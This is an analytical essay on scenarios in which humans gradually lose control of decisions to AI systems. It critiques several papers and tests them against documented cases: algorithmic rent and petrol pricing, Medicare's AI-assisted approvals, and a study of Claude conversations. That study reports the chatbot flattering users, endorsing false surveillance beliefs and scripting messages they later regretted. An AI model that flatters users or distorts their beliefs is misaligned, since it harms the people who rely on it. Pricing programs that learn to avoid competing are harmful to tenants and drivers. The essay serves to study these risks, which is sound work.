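The paper is strongest on the check. In Part I of his essay, Christiano left repairs to an unspecified "we", while Kulveit and colleagues explain what gives each group its influence and how the group would lose it. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a police officer's refusal to fire on a crowd matters because somebody has to do the firing. Readers can recognise these roles, and the same explanation applies to both.

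The deployer gets the lowest score possible for a story that mentions one, because "states" covers both an army that buys autonomous weapons and a town council that buys software to sort planning applications and could cancel its contract next year.

On the last question, the paper suggests measuring the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the complexity of legislation and the share of popular content that people create. Two of its authors have since helped study disempowerment in real conversations with the chatbot Claude. The proposed measures are sensible, but the authors don't say what result would change their minds. If AI made half of all corporate decisions and people's lives kept improving, the authors could still call it relative disempowerment.

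### Asking for a story

One reader liked the paper's central idea but asked online for a concrete example. He wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI systems whose values no human shares, while the remaining people starved. He kept arriving at a different ending. If AI systems mostly do what their owners want, the profits of automated companies go to shareholders, who notice if something is going badly wrong and can change it. A few people then have far too much power, which is terrible for everyone else but doesn't disempower humanity as a whole. He asked how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people.

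One of the authors replied, speaking only for himself. He said that he had very little idea what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own firms. A chief executive who notices a harm can close a department, but that won't stop the harm if every competitor is doing the same thing. He also expected AI systems to gain decision-making power in practice without gaining any legal rights. These points are reasonable, but they don't give the sequence of events the reader had asked for. The reader replied that he still couldn't see why the shareholders wouldn't end up rich.

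Another author came closer while answering a different critic. He imagined a government using an AI system slightly more capable than people. Officials disagree about whether its instructions should put world peace or the national interest first, so the system gets a muddle of both. Rival factions keep trying to edit the instructions, and the system ends up mainly serving the growth of one part of the government, with everyone else permanently marginalized. In a few sentences, the story includes a deployer, a decision about what the instructions should say and a reason nobody fixes them, so it would score higher than the paper on the first question.

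It also shows why the reader's objection is hard to answer. The faction that wins the fight over the instructions is made up of people, at least at first, so the story begins as a power grab. For the story to end with humanity disempowered, the author would need to explain how the winners later lose control of the system they fought over.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, published a year before *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different slow route to catastrophe. She argues against the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which requires a single decisive event. On her *accumulative hypothesis*, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. That shock could be modest. For example, a small cyberattack might bring down a banking system that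 had already lost the public's trust, even though a healthy one might survive a large attack.

Kasirzadeh calls her scenario "Perfect Storm MISTER". As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, the letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Researchers already study all of these, which is much of her paper's appeal, because it connects people who work on biased or intrusive software today with people who worry about extinction. Kasirzadeh quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton saying that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics. If harms accumulate, the two sets of concerns may be about early and late stages of one process.

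The list adds kinds of harm to the story, not deployers. "Surveillance" could mean a police force with cameras or an employer who reads staff messages, and different people would have to stop each one. Kasirzadeh also leaves setting the critical thresholds to later work, so nobody can say yet how much trust would have to be lost to cross one.

The two accounts end more differently than their similar names suggest. Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes fragile and breaks. The state that Kulveit and colleagues fear might work extremely well, with little crime and efficient public services, yet have no use for its citizens. More blackouts and bank failures would support her account but not obviously theirs. The remedies may also conflict, since a government could make its power grid more resilient by letting AI run it.

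### Three retellings

*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retells the argument with more human actors. A financial firm's AI system trades better than its rivals' human traders. Politicians win elections with the help of AI advisers. These early adopters are winning, so they don't feel disempowered, and their success leads competitors to copy them. Later, officials find that they don't understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Media companies use AI to make entertainment so addictive that it begins to affect politics.

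The most useful addition is a corporate board that tries to overrule its AI system and sees the share price collapse, because the system's strategy was better. Critch's boards stopped checking their software to save time, whereas this board checks and objects, and investors punish it. Someone could look for this by comparing share prices at companies whose boards reject an AI system's advice and at companies whose boards accept it. The problem is also harder to fix here, because a law requiring boards to review AI decisions wouldn't protect them from their shareholders. The firm, the board and the media companies have no names, so the deployer would score a 2.

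About a year after *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors listed ten ways of explaining or arguing for the idea. Several compare it to something larger, such as evolution or capitalism, which makes it less specific. Two are more helpful. One describes companies and governments as pursuing quarterly profits, GDP or national security, which gives the story clearer measures than the paper did. The other is about standardised work. A company that makes its call-centre staff follow a strict script, because scripts are cheap and reliable, has already taken decisions away from them. He acknowledges that this can happen with very simple technology, and he isn't sure how far back the process goes.

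The call centre is a good example because almost everyone has argued with somebody who wasn't allowed to help. But the example also makes it harder to say what AI adds. If the employee already had to follow a script instead of using her judgement, replacing her with a chatbot may change little for the caller. It matters more to the company, which loses the last person who could have told a manager that the script was wrong.

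The author also discusses deskilling, the loss of human abilities from relying on AI. He doesn't fully accept that it leads to total disempowerment, although it is central to the most formal retelling.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) starts with what governments pay attention to. AI systems that select information because it attracts attention make dramatic events seem urgent, so governments spend on visible crises instead of prevention. Experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work. Eventually governments can't judge the AI systems' recommendations and have to accept them, along with whatever values the designers gave the systems years before.

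Sahoo expresses this as an equation for *capacity*, the ability of people in an institution to challenge and change the AI's recommendations. Each year's capacity is the previous year's multiplied by 1 − δD − α. D is the share of decisions the institution delegates, δ is the rate at which delegating erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. With Sahoo's main values of 0.08 for δ and 0.09 for α, an institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its capacity a year and has about 6% left after 15 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these values, and at 8 to 50 years with others.

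The equation has no term for hiring or training anyone, so the institution's capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption, and changing the values can only alter how quickly it arrives. Sahoo finds it reassuring that the decline becomes irreversible whichever values are used, but that result follows from the assumption.

The sources for the values are also doubtful. Sahoo supports an 8% annual loss by citing a 1989 book as evidence about the privatisation of the UK Prison Service, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992.

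The paper then turns to a real institution, the US federal government. By Sahoo's classification, its spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and didn't recover after the financial crisis. Sahoo also says that prevention fell from about 86% of all federal spending to about 52%. That can't be right, since the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Perhaps the percentages are shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. No AI system made these spending decisions, so the dollar figures, if correct, would show that a government can neglect prevention by itself.

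Two of the paper's smaller ideas are better than its model. The first is to count how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations, which a government department could do from its own records. A falling number might mean that officials had lost the ability to object, or only that the system had improved, so someone would also have to check a sample of the decisions. The second is "legitimacy laundering", in which an agency lets citizens appeal against automated decisions and cites this as proof that people are in charge, even though almost every appeal fails. This idea identifies a specific check and how it can fail while appearing to work, and it could be tested wherever an agency publishes how many appeals succeed.

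### Where are the people who object?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that slow scenarios leave out negative feedback, and that this matters more than leaving out the deployer's name. Societies produce negative feedback when they react in ways that slow a process down, as when workers who expect to lose their jobs vote for a party that promises to protect them. He examines the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues as the leading examples and finds only positive feedback, in which each development makes the next one worse. Companies replace workers, become richer and influence the government, which lets them replace more workers. Jedlička says the scenarios show people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

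He traces this to *technological determinism*, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Both papers describe society as a set of interacting systems. He says this approach is legitimate, but sociologists have long criticised it for neglecting conflict and the choices people make.

People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they take their money out and it fails. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of redundancies may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it. Predictions can also change what they predict. Marx forecast a conflict between workers and capitalists, and political movements then used his forecast to organise one. A widely read warning about gradual disempowerment could help prevent it.

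Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI. Those whose income depends on AI, including employees of AI companies and their suppliers, might defend it as a bloc he calls "AI-loyalists". People who know AI mainly through losing a job or being watched might form a resistance. Personal attachment could strengthen either side. He cites a 2026 study in which children bonded within days with robots at home that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Some people who grow up like that may defend AI, while others may come to resent a machine that tells them what to do.

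He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has stronger protection for workers and stricter AI laws than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has much tighter control over how companies deploy AI. The same technology could therefore lead to different results in each place.

His central proposal is to separate the *technological singularity*, a threshold at which AI development changes everything, from what he calls the *social singularity*, the point at which people's expectation of that threshold becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. The social singularity could come first, and might even prevent the technological one.

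Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and explain why each would stop working, so the charge that the scenarios contain no negative feedback is a little unfair to them. But they don't describe resistance that succeeds for a while, or anyone in particular who starts it. Jedlička leaves a similar gap. His blocs are groups of people with a shared attitude, and he doesn't say which decision they would fight over or who would win. He acknowledges that he hasn't specified the conditions under which each of his mechanisms would become decisive.

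### Does resistance last?

Jedlička points to existing resistance, including hunger strikes against the development of more advanced AI, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and strikes in the creative industries. He concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. His historical examples don't look encouraging either. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but the direct effects were often short-lived. Parliament made breaking the textile machines punishable by death. He also acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks.

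Hollywood's writers had more success when members of the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. They won a contract under which studios couldn't require them to use it. The slow scenarios leave out events like this, which had deployers (the studios), a decision (who or what writes the script) and a check that changed what the deployers could do. The strike also supports Jedlička's point about timing, because the writers acted on what they expected AI to do to their jobs rather than waiting to be replaced.

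Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of that and still say the strike supports their argument. The writers won because the studios needed scripts and couldn't get them elsewhere. If software could write a series that audiences liked, a strike would cost the studios much less, and the next contract would probably be weaker. Kulveit and colleagues expect this, since they say that unions will have less leverage against employers with AI alternatives.

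Their other reply is that competition weakens resistance over time, even where the people resisting win at first. Following a rule that limits AI usually means giving up some profit or convenience, and the more companies have to give up, the more they gain by evading the rule. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be those whose people have lost the most influence. In Hollywood's case, a producer outside the agreement could use AI scripts to make programmes more cheaply and take the studios' viewers. The reply fails for television if studios that keep human writers hold on to their audiences for years after their rivals have stopped using human writers.

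Jedlička's best answer is that early choices can last even when they aren't the most efficient. His example is the width of railway tracks. Britain settled a dispute between railway companies with a law in 1846, and the US adopted the same width largely because the Union won the Civil War. That width replaced more than twenty others. Once everyone had built tracks and trains to fit, changing it would have been extremely expensive. A requirement for human approval could become permanent in the same way if courts or hospitals designed their procedures around it while they still needed people. But the railway example favours whoever acts first, so an early decision to remove people could become just as permanent.

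How much competition matters then depends on how much a deployer loses by holding back. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author has called this the main question. People may be fine if they can coordinate their way out of the trap without giving up much, but they may knowingly walk into it if they would have to give up a lot. The loss will vary greatly between decisions. Requiring a judge to approve every prison sentence delays a court by hours or days, but the court has no competitor waiting to take its cases. A trading firm that required a person to approve every order would lose most of its trades to faster firms.

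## Writing a named version from documented cases

Naming a deployer makes it easier to find out what it would lose by keeping a person in charge. Landlords, petrol stations and health insurers already use software to make or recommend decisions, and courts, economists and government agencies have recorded a good deal about how they do it. A writer can therefore replace parts of a vague passage in a slow failure story with facts. The rewrites in this section are illustrations made for this reference and don't predict what any of the organisations in them will do.

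### The procedure

The writer starts by choosing one decision rather than one company. A large landlord, for example, decides which buildings to buy, which repairs to put off and what rent to ask, and different people would have to check each of those decisions. The writer then finds a deployer with records, such as court filings, official contracts or published research, of using software to make the chosen decision. Before writing the passage, the writer answers the eight checklist questions from those records, leaving a gap wherever they don't contain an answer.

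Every clause in the passage gets one of three marks. A clause is *documented* if a record supports it directly, *inferred* if it depends on disputable reasoning, and *conjectured* if no record supports it. "The landlord uses the program" might be documented, "it uses the program because rents go up" inferred, and "in ten years nobody there will know how to set a rent" conjectured. Without the marks, the documented clause makes the conjectured one sound better supported than it is.

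Court filings give one side's account, so only the plain facts in them, such as who licensed which product, count as documented here. A claim that somebody did harm or broke the law counts as inferred until a court decides it. Court records are also a biased sample, because a case usually gets that far when somebody noticed the harm and could pay a lawyer. A story built on such cases will therefore tend to make the checks look better than they are.

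### Rents

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells landlords software that recommends rents. In 2022 ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, described how landlords were using it, and the US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. In January 2025 the department added six landlords to the case as defendants. Together they manage more than 1.3 million apartments.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Pinnacle, one of the six, gave RealPage private information about its business, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, as did competing landlords. RealPage's software used this information to recommend rents to all of them. Pinnacle reviewed the recommendations every day and used them to set rents for each type of flat and even for single units. The company's records should show how often its employees changed the recommended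 rents, and therefore how much of the decision it had handed over to the software.

The Justice Department argues that a landlord who can't see rivals' private figures is more likely to cut the rent to fill an empty flat, and that landlords have less reason to do so once they all take advice from a model that uses everyone's figures. It also said that the software had features designed to limit rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing landlords shared sensitive information.

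RealPage replied that landlords use its software on less than 10% of US rental units and that a housing shortage is the main reason for high rents, according to the legal website Justia. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Both figures could be right, but the local one matters more to tenants because they look for an apartment in one city.

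The best evidence of harm would be a comparison of rents with and without the software. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim made one in *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023). Landlords who used pricing software raised rents more than others in good times and cut them more in bad times, as a well-run business would. But in areas where more landlords used such software, rents were higher even in buildings without it. The second finding supports the government's case, although software may also spread fastest where rents are about to rise anyway.

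Most of the defendants have settled. The Justice Department's case page, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, lists proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August, RealPage in November and LivCor in December. Willow Bridge followed in July 2026 and Pinnacle in September. That left Camden as the only one of the six landlords that hadn't settled, according to the apartment industry trade publication Multifamily Dive.

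Under its settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' private information when it recommends rents, though it can still train its models on such information that is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent decreases, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage pays the government no damages and admits no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. A judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

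Renters did better in a separate case against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, in which a court approved settlements in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The states that sued alongside the Justice Department are still pursuing RealPage, and a judge has refused to dismiss their claims (Perlman, 2026, *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*). So no trial has yet established that the software raised anyone's rent. The District of Columbia's jury trial was set for March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date (Monterose, 2026, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

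### Petrol

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, suggests that prices can rise without private data, the assumed source of the problem in the settlements. German stations have to report every price change to a public database, so any station can see what its rivals charge. The paper examines what happened after software that sets prices automatically became widely available there around 2017.

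The economists didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. A station that starts using it should change its prices more often, make smaller changes and respond faster to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted abruptly at about the same time, the economists counted the station as an adopter. But stations might have bought the software because they already expected higher margins. To rule this out, the economists used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict its own adoption, since a head office is less likely to be reacting to conditions on one street.

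Average margins at adopting stations rose by about 9%, but those with no competitor nearby saw no increase. If the software had raised margins by pricing petrol better, those stations should have gained too, so it probably weakened competition instead. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software but didn't change if only one did. The rise began about a year after the second station adopted. The programs may have needed that long to learn that a price cut brings little extra business when the rival matches it within minutes.

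The economists inferred adoption from prices, so they couldn't tell whether two neighbouring stations had bought from the same supplier. This matters for naming because two programs that separately learn to avoid a price war pose a different problem from one supplier that advises both stations.

The results also complicate the usual explanation for why companies hand decisions to software. In the Production Web, companies automate because they would otherwise fall behind. But when only one of two rival petrol stations adopted the software, neither station's margin changed. Margins rose once both had it, because they competed less. The software may have saved the first adopter some work, but on this evidence a station that held back wasn't under much pressure to adopt it.

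### One passage, before and after

Real estate is one of the industries in Critch's first version of the Production Web. Shortened and paraphrased, the part of his story that covers it goes roughly like this:

> Companies in real estate and other industries let software manage them, because companies that don't fall behind. The software makes deals faster than people can follow. Courts do little because consumers are getting low prices. By the time people are sure the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

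A named version, with setting rents as the decision, might read:

> In 2024 Pinnacle, one of the largest apartment managers in the United States, used RealPage's software to help set its rents *(documented)*. Competing landlords used it too, and all of them gave RealPage private data about their leases *(documented)*. Pinnacle wanted more revenue from the buildings it managed *(inferred)*, and without the software it would have known less about the market than its rivals *(inferred)*. Tenants paid more than they would have if the landlords had competed *(inferred)*. In September 2026 Pinnacle agreed to stop using software that relies on competitors' private data *(documented)*. It then set rents with its own program *(inferred)*, which learned from public listings that whenever it cut a rent, rival programs cut theirs too *(conjectured)*. The landlords had made no agreement, so the government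 had nobody to sue *(conjectured)*. By 2035 the program also decided which buildings to repair, sell and pull down, and the employees who used to make those decisions had left *(conjectured)*. When a city ordered landlords to put people back in charge, the landlords replied that nobody knew how to do the work *(conjectured)*. The city's pension fund, which had invested in the same buildings, persuaded the council to drop the order *(conjectured)*.

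Everything after the clause about Pinnacle's own program is undocumented, but some of the conjectures are stronger than others. Evidence from German petrol stations gives some support to the idea that programs could learn from public prices alone not to undercut one another. Clarke's argument about lost skills makes it plausible that experienced employees would leave, although nobody has shown this happening at a landlord. The pension fund is invented because the story needs somebody with a reason to stop the city. Without it, the council would probably just give the landlords two years to hire people.

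The records also contradict the original's claim about low prices. The government accuses RealPage's customers of keeping prices high, which is what antitrust officials look for. If the Production Web ever forms, its landlords may be among the first companies investigated.

Critch's claim that the actors are interchangeable holds up well for the landlords. Willow Bridge manages over 240,000 rental units and faced nearly the same allegations, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Proposed Settlement With Property Manager Targets Algorithmic Pricing Coordination*. The documented clauses would need almost no changes beyond replacing Pinnacle's name with Willow Bridge's and September with July. RealPage, the supplier, is much harder to replace because competing landlords all sent it their data, so its name matters more in this case.

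### Medical approvals

Unlike a landlord, a public insurer has no rivals, so it needs a different reason to hand over a decision. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. On 1 January 2026 it began a six-year trial in six states, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies now use AI to help decide whether certain treatments, including nerve stimulators and some knee operations, meet Medicare's rules. In Texas the company is Cohere Health.

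The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the trial, has published who makes each decision. A company can use software to examine a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Doctors can treat a patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of its work. Prevented spending is the clearest proxy in any of the cases. CMS wants to prevent useless treatment, but it saves the same amount of money when a company refuses a treatment that the patient needed. The quality adjustment is supposed to distinguish the two kinds of refusal, so the trial's success depends largely on whether CMS can recognise a wrong one.

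A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it with more evidence as often as she likes, and can discuss it with a reviewer. But neither she nor her patient can formally appeal until she has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused to pay for it. That protects a hospital that can afford to wait for its money much better than a patient who gives up and goes home. Such a patient never files an appeal, so a low number of appeals wouldn't prove that the refusals were right.

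The clinician's signature is the check most likely to become a formality. A clinician who sees the software's conclusion first and has a long queue of requests may start agreeing with it out of habit. To find out whether that happens, CMS could publish how often clinicians disagree with the software and ask independent doctors to review a random sample of refusals. The law that authorizes such trials requires CMS to evaluate each one and publish the evaluation. A report that Medicare had saved money wouldn't be enough, because the companies earn more when it does.

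WISeR is a poor basis for a frightening story about lock-in. The trial ends in 2031 unless the government extends it, and CMS could stop it earlier. Medicare also didn't have a large staff approving these treatments in advance, so there aren't many human skills to lose. A writer could imagine Congress building the savings into its budget and then being unable to give them up, as has happened with other savings, but that story would be more about budgets than about AI.

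### Conversations with Claude

Kulveit and colleagues worry about people who let machines shape their beliefs and relationships. In these cases, the person who hands over the decision may be alone with a phone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of such influence, examined 1.5 million conversations held with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time, and their two co-authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

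They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that he believes something false, makes a value judgement that isn't really his own or acts against his values. It's rarely clear from a chat log what somebody's values are, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could push the user in one of these directions. They rated this potential from none to severe for each of the three kinds. A user who wants help wording one message would rate low, while one who leaves decisions to Claude in several parts of his life would rate severe.

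A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and wrote summaries, which the researchers grouped to find common patterns without reading private messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a fairly generous standard on a four-level scale, since a conversation that a person rated moderate would count as a match even if the model rated it mild or severe. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

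Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 1,100. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this. Usually Claude had agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed, rather than making something up. In some conversations, it agreed that relatives or government agencies were secretly watching the user.

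The rates were much higher when they included moderate cases, and they depended on the subject.

| Subject of the conversation | Moderate or severe potential of any kind |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Software development made up about 40% of all use, so most of what happens in conversations about people's private lives doesn't show up in the average. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending each message, and the users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes.

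The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. They found signs of a distorted view of reality, such as acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations, and of actions against the user's own values in 0.018%. Some people came back to say they regretted sending a message because it hadn't sounded like them. These figures are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot. The data come from one week of conversations with one company's product, and the study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over time.

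Another dataset covers about a year of conversations that users chose to rate. Moderate and severe cases became more common in it, especially after May 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average. That is the most worrying result for a slow failure story, because companies use human feedback to train their models. If Anthropic trained Claude only to please people in the moment, it could easily make the problem worse. The study doesn't show that this happened, and companies now also use other kinds of training.

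Sharma and colleagues connect these conversations to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI. If such teams do better than people working alone, but their work reflects the users' values less well, more and more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want before any AI system works independently. The mechanism is clear, but most of the troubling conversations were about private life, where nobody was competing for customers.

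Clarke also considered the loss of skills central, but the study's definition counts it as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on it. On this view, someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing that matters. By the same reasoning, a landlord who forgot how to set rents wouldn't count as disempowered as long as the program did what he wanted. The study might therefore find no problem in a society that was becoming unable to take its decisions back.

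### Where the records stop

| Question | Rents | Medical approvals | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Pinnacle (documented) | CMS and its contractors (documented) | Anthropic (documented) |
| Decision | What rent to ask (documented) | Whether a treatment meets the rules (documented) | What to believe, or write to a partner (documented) |
| Measure | Revenue (inferred) | Spending prevented, adjusted for quality (documented) | Users' approval (inferred) |
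| Reason for handing over | More revenue, rivals' use of the software (inferred) | Less wasteful spending (documented) | Ready-made answers that users like (inferred) |
| Check | Antitrust law, after a delay (documented) | A clinician who may stop disagreeing (conjectured) | The user's own judgement, weakened by flattery (inferred) |
| Harm | Higher rents (inferred) | Patients go without care they need (conjectured) | False beliefs and regretted messages (documented) |
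| Irreversibility | Nobody left who can do the work (conjectured) | A budget that relies on the savings (conjectured) | People who no longer trust themselves (conjectured) |
| Evidence against | Rents no higher where landlords use the software | Independent doctors uphold nearly all refusals | Long-term users regret no more than new ones |

Records can identify the deployer and the decision in every column, and they contain at least some information about the measure and the pressure. None of them documents a point of no return. Better research would fill some other gaps, such as whether patients go without care, but not this one, because each of these deployers can still withdraw its system.

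*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and includes a case study of each. The miscoordination case involves AI drivers that have learned different rules of the road and get in each other's way. The conflict case involves war games in which language models playing national leaders escalate, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons. Only the collusion case, the German petrol stations, has real deployers, and a driver who dislikes their prices can still complain to a competition authority run by people.

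### Is the named version just a regulatory problem?

Once the companies are named, the story about rents looks a lot like price-fixing, which has been illegal in the United States since 1890. Competitors have long looked for intermediaries to pass information between them, and it makes little legal difference if the intermediary is a program. Officials investigated and sued, most of the companies settled, and renters are getting nearly $360 million. The remaining arguments are ordinary too. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Says Willow Bridge's RealPage Deal Needs No Tweaks*, described a dispute about whether the settlement should treat renewals differently from first-time leases, which can be settled without a theory of human disempowerment.

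A sceptic could go further and say that every slow failure story will stop being frightening once somebody fills in the details, because only the vagueness made it frightening. Once the story names Pinnacle instead of "companies" and CMS instead of "the state", readers can see that Pinnacle has a regulator and that the CMS programme has an end date.

Blaming regulators for not doing enough is a poor defence of the slow failure story, because weak enforcement is also a familiar problem, and voters can elect someone who will enforce the law more strictly. In the RealPage case, the strength of enforcement is disputed. Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* quoted one critic who said the settlement gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing". *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the government maintains the deal fully resolves the problem.

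The petrol stations are a better reason for doubt. US law on price-fixing generally requires some kind of agreement, and two programs that separately learn not to start a price war haven't made one. RealPage's landlords were relatively easy to sue because they had signed contracts, shared data and attended meetings. If they all used separate programs and public listings, tenants might pay just as much and the government would have a far weaker case. Today's rules wouldn't be enough in that situation, but a legislature could change them, for example by restricting how quickly prices can respond to a rival's.

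The terms of Pinnacle's settlement show what regulators would lose if fewer people worked there. The government can interview Pinnacle's employees, and those responsible for pricing must swear, under penalty of perjury, that they haven't shared sensitive data with other landlords or agreed with them on which software to use. Both checks depend on employees who know what the company is doing and fear prison. Officials can also inspect the code of Pinnacle's own pricing program, and could still do so without those employees. But learning from its code why a trained model recommends a certain rent is much harder than asking the person who used to set the rent.

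That is still a forecast, and regulators might get better at reading software as fast as companies cut staff. The settlements already establish a narrower point. They restrict which data the software can use and what landlords can tell one another, but they don't require anyone to set rents by hand. Pinnacle can keep its own program, or buy one from another supplier if the supplier certifies that it follows the rules. This makes sense under competition law, which protects tenants from landlords who don't compete, whether a person or a program chooses the price.

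So regulation can work as intended while the handover of decisions to software continues. If the slow failure story is about high rents, the named version is a familiar problem with a familiar remedy. But that remedy doesn't address people losing the ability to take decisions back, and no official in the case was responsible for asking whether it should. To find out whether Pinnacle had lost that ability, someone would have to check whether it could still set its rents for a month with the software switched off.

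## What added detail gains and what it costs

The named story about Pinnacle is less likely to come true than the vague story it replaced. The vague story requires only that companies somehow lose control of their decisions to software. The named one also requires pricing programs that learn not to undercut each other, a city council that orders a repair, and a pension fund that stops it.

### The arithmetic

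Suppose somebody believes there is a 20% chance that people will permanently lose control of important decisions to many AI systems. A writer turns this general claim into a story by adding five details. Each has a 70% chance of being right if the claim and all the earlier details are right. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.20 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4%. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured them.

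The general claim is still 20% likely. It would be true if landlords kept control of rents while health insurers lost control of approvals, or if something other than a pension fund stopped the city. A critic who shows that the pension fund is far-fetched weakens the case for one story but doesn't affect the other 16.6 percentage points.

If two stories can't both come true, the probability that either does is the sum of their probabilities. Five such stories at 3.4% each make about 17%, which leaves about 3% for all the stories nobody has written. If two stories could both come true, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so the reader has to subtract it once: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

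Adding up stories can also expose a bad guess about the general claim. A sixth separate story at 3.4% would bring the total to slightly more than the 20% given to the general claim. The total can't exceed that figure, because each story is one way for the general claim to be true. Whoever made the estimates would have to lower some of them or raise the 20%.

Details that are already confirmed don't reduce a story's probability. If records established three of the five details, and learning this left the general claim at 20%, the story's probability would be 0.20 × 0.7², or 9.8%. This is a good reason to build a story from court filings, but most of the details that matter for lock-in are about the future, so filings can't confirm them.

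### Why detail feels like evidence

People often judge a scenario more probable when it includes more detail, although added detail can't make it more probable. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

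The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. An invasion followed by a suspension is only one way a suspension could happen, so it can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Forecasters made the same error with oil, giving 0.22% to a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% to that fall together with a dramatic price rise.

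Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. The detail about Poland may have helped those who read it by showing them a route to the suspension that the others hadn't imagined. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because people make the same mistake when they see both options. In another of the 1983 paper's experiments, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all.

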